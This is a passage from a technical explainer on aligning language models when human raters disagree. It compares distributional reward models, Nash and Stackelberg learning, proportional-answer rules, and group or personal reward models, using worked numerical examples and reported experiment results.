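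Developers can test any such weight by checking whether it predicts a held-back rater's vote. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) did this for strength of preference in the HelpSteer3 dataset. When the other raters expressed strong preferences, the held-back rater agreed with them only 3.65 percentage points more often than when they expressed weak ones. A developer with several votes on each pair doesn't need a proxy and can use the split in votes as the label.

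### A spread of scores for each response

A Bradley–Terry reward model can't reproduce the 100 raters' majorities even when it trains on the exact vote shares. Giving each response a range of possible scores removes this limit. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The loss when x beats y is

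−log Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction inside is the lead of x measured against the combined spread, so a wide spread on either response brings the predicted vote closer to even. A second version replaces the normal curve with a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

These values fit the running example closely:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 1st percentile |
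|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 20 | −40.5 |
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The model then predicts that 60 percent of raters prefer B to A, 62 percent prefer B to C, and nearly all prefer A to C. A wider spread for B would bring the 62 percent figure closer to 60. The spread identifies B as the divisive response, although one can't tell from it whether raters feel strongly about B or answer erratically.

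Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with a measure of explained variance:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A value of 1 means that the responses themselves account for all the variation in scores. They computed it for HH-RLHF, the dataset in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness:

| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², fixed score levels |
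|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect the mixture without data on which objective each rater used. The measure has no absolute scale, since a value of 0.53 corresponds to mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other. It is useful for comparing datasets under the same version of the model.

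The spread of scores can also change which response ranks higher. In the test on 187 jailbreak pairs, the standard reward model fitted to both kinds of data preferred the harmful response 25.1 percent of the time. The version with fixed score levels did worse when it ranked responses by their mean score, at 32.1 percent. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their scores instead, its rate fell to 13.4 percent. The other version improved less, to 20.3 percent. With the percentile ranking, the fixed-level version was 66.2 percent accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2 percent for the standard model. The gain therefore came from ranking responses cautiously, which a model with a single score per response can't do.

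Ranking by a low percentile effectively gives a minority a veto. In the running example, ranking by the mean gives BAC, but ranking by the 1st percentile gives ACB, the order the 40 reported. B comes first at any percentile above about the 40th and last at any below about the 38th. The veto is sensible if the 40 object that B is dangerous, but hard to justify if they merely dislike its style. The method works with ordinary anonymous comparisons and takes little more compute than a standard reward model, but someone has to choose the percentile.

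### Lotteries that usually return one answer

A language model doesn't have to give the same answer every time, so a training target can be a set of probabilities instead of an order. Voting theorists call such a set a *lottery*. One lottery beats another if, when we draw a response from each, more raters on average prefer the first response to the second than the reverse. A *maximal lottery* is one that no other lottery beats.

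In the running example, the maximal lottery is B with certainty. Suppose a model answers B 60 percent of the time and A 40 percent. Against a model that always answers B, it ties when it answers B and loses by 20 raters when it answers A, so it loses by 8 on average. Any chance of A or C would make a lottery worse than B alone, even if the majorities for B were 51 to 49.

Nash learning trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. The developer fits a model that predicts how many raters prefer one response to another, then trains two language models against each other, each to produce the preferred response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random and nothing holds the models near their starting point.

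They also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 comparisons sampled from the five-person profile in the running example. After standard reward-based training, the model almost always gave the response corresponding to A, while after training with a method from the Nash family, it almost always gave B. When they removed C from the profile, both methods produced models that gave B. With three raters whose rankings form a cycle, the Nash-style model gave each response about a third of the time, while the reward-based model settled on one.

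*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves the general rule that, if no pair ties and the drift penalty is negligible, Nash learning returns a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the votes, so Nash learning always returns the fourth. When the solution mixes responses, it mixes at least three, so the output never shows a disagreement over just two.

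Even when the majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery's probabilities don't measure support. In Condorcet's example with 60 raters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10. The lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 60 percent for a, 25 percent for b and 15 percent for c. Kemeny and Borda both put b first.

The paper is more optimistic about diversity. It proves, under the same assumptions as its theorem on cycles, that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. But this result also applies to small panels, and a developer with enough raters would usually get a single answer again.

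Nash learning therefore follows majority preferences without forcing them into a single order. It takes more computation than fitting scores, because two models have to train against each other, and it doesn't help the 40 in the minority.

### Answers in proportion to support

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model give each response about as often as raters rank it first. Pairwise data limit this share without revealing it. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each of the others, so its share of first places can't exceed the smallest share of raters who prefer it in any pairing. The method finds this smallest share, u, for every response and divides each u by the sum of them all to get the probability that the model gives that response.

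For the 100 raters, u is 40 percent for A, 60 percent for B and zero for C. These add up to 100 percent, so the model answers A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent, which matches their shares of first places. In Condorcet's cycle the values add up to 117 percent, and the model answers a 36 percent of the time, b 39 percent and c 26 percent. Each response is then guaranteed at least 1/1.17, or 86 percent, of its share of first places.

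This conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner, because proportionality requires the model to answer A some of the time, and A is not the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues offer a parameter, also called β, that moves between the two by multiplying each u by e^(βu) before rescaling. With β at 10, B's share in the running example rises from 60 to 92 percent.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The films chosen by reward-based training won 78 percent of comparisons against a film chosen at random, but some people's favourites had no chance of being chosen. Those chosen by the proportional rule won 60 percent, and every film got at least 49 percent of its share of first places on average. The results with language models were weaker. In a synthetic test with ten colours, the worst-served colour got 9 percent of its share, compared with practically none under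 DPO. On a dataset of ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 judged pairs on behalf of groups with different tastes in style, the figure was 50 percent, compared with 38 percent for DPO. For groups that differed in expertise, it was 14 percent, compared with 13 percent for DPO.

The rule also resists misreporting. A bound in the paper shows that neither the 60 nor the 40 in the running example can raise their favourite's share by lying. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem for this rule, though not for maximal lotteries. Suppose the model can also produce a paraphrase of B, and all raters choose between the two versions at random. Both versions then have a u of 50 percent, A's stays at 40 percent, and A's share of the answers falls from 40 to 29 percent. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a developer would have to group responses by meaning before applying the rule.

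Proportional answers represent the population, but they give only 52 percent of the panel their favourite (60 percent of the 60 and 40 percent of the 40), compared with 60 percent if the model always answers B. Each of the 40 gets their last choice 60 percent of the time. Giving more than 60 percent of the panel their favourite requires information about who is asking.

### Several reward models without rater identities

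Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, each with a weight and a consistent order. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses x and y, the models that rank x above y have a share of the total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer x. In the running example, a set with one model of weight 0.6 that ranks BAC and another of weight 0.4 that ranks ACB is exactly calibrated.

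The method doesn't need to know who gave each answer, but it does need several raters per pair, because one vote can't show how raters are split. In this example, the shares also determine the groups. Everyone prefers A to C, which leaves only three possible orders, and only one mix of those three matches the shares for the other two pairs. Usually many mixes fit the same shares, so Halpern and colleagues look for any calibrated set and don't claim to recover real groups of people.

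The procedure adds one model at a time, training each on the gap between the raters' shares and the current set's predictions. After each addition, it recalculates all the weights. In tests with Llama 3 8B on four datasets, two to four models predicted the shares for new prompts better than any single reward model that picks a winner for each pair. The gains levelled off at around six models.

That baseline is easy to beat because it treats a 60–40 preference as certain. On the 100 raters' profile, the average squared error is 0.107 for the fixed order BAC, 0.031 for the probabilities from a Bradley–Terry fit, and zero for the set of two. A set of models can therefore be more accurate than one reward model, but the advantage is smaller than the comparison with the experiment's baseline suggests.

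Once the models are trained, the system can show every model's answer side by side or combine the answers, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. A combined answer needs its own ratings because no rater has seen it. Training time grows in proportion to the number of models, and each reward model needs its own language model.

### Group and personal reward models

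If the developer knows who gave each answer, the most direct approach is to fit a separate reward model to each group or person. A simpler and more common adjustment multiplies the difference between two scores by a reliability factor for each rater. Liu and colleagues call this restrictive because it summarises each rater in one number. It can't represent the 100 raters, because any positive factor leaves the order of the scores unchanged and a negative factor reverses every pair, including A over C, on which both groups agree.

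Fully separate models need far more data. A reward model built on LLaMA 7B uses 4,096 features of each response, so fitting only a separate final layer for each of 100 raters means estimating 409,600 weights. Liu and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to compute each person's weights from recorded information about them, using a shared low-rank table. With ten personal traits and a table of rank 2, this leaves about 8,200 free parameters. But two people with the same traits then get the same reward model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

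Dividing raters into groups quickly leaves too few in each. Three yes-or-no traits divide 100 raters into eight groups of about 13. If 60 percent of the people a group represents prefer B, a majority of its 13 raters will still prefer A about 23 percent of the time. The developer should pool the groups' data wherever they agree, as everyone does on A over C.

Someone also has to decide which groups exist and who belongs to them. If the developer defines groups by age and sex, people who differ in religion or politics still share a model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* decides how much raters count by drawing on sortition, which uses a lottery to form a panel that matches a population on chosen traits. This selects people more fairly, but someone still has to choose the traits. Letting users pick a model avoids guessing which group they belong to, but they may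 then only hear views they already hold. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly for that reason.

Liu and colleagues see the central statistical problem here as choosing whether to estimate average utility, one group's utility, one person's utility or a compromise.

### When the model has to act one way

Varied answers are a poor safeguard, so when a rule exists to prevent harm, the developer needs one decision that holds every time. Suppose 10 percent of raters think a model should comply with a dangerous request. A proportional model complies one time in ten, so a user who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting the answer. A set of reward models has the same weakness if one of them is permissive and users can choose their model.

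The same applies when people are entitled to equal treatment. Two students who submit the same essay should get the same mark, even if the raters who trained the model disagreed about it. An agent that deletes files or sends payments also can't satisfy both sides by alternating between them. On highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the disagreement, although an answer meant to be neutral can still be slanted.

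A model can also commit to one answer and then offer alternatives. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) object that Nash learning's random answers are undesirable where consistency matters. They train a Leader to give the first answer and a Follower to respond to it with one that raters would prefer. Without drift penalties, varying the first answer would not improve the Leader's results. In Condorcet's cycle, the Leader would choose b, whose worst defeat is the narrowest. The Follower would reply with a, and applying the Follower to each new answer would give c and then b, so a user could see all three. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the Follower's answers beat those from reward-based and Nash training, while the Leader did about as well as Nash training.

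In the running example, this method also leaves out the minority. The Leader answers B, and the Follower can only repeat it because no response beats B.

### Matching the target to the purpose

| What the model has to produce | Why raters disagree | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that someone can check | Error | One order, corrected by outside evidence |
| A refusal, a mark or an irreversible action | Different values | One order from a stated rule, with a record of each majority |
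| One everyday answer for all users | Mild or unstable preferences | One reward model trained on vote shares |
| One answer when majorities form a lasting cycle | Different values | The response with the narrowest worst defeat, with alternatives on request |
| Advice on a contested question | Different values | Several reward models, with their answers side by side |
| Many outputs for a large audience, such as story ideas | Lasting differences in taste | Answers in proportion to support |
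| Help for one known person | Lasting differences, with rater identities on record | A group or personal reward model |
| Nothing yet, because the data are of mixed or unknown origin | Unknown | A spread of scores, to find disputed responses before choosing |

Most products will need more than one of these targets. A medical assistant could use a single order for drug doses and a personal reward model for how bluntly it delivers bad news. The developer needs a reliable way to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because applying the personal reward model to doses could lead the assistant to tell patients the dose they want to hear.
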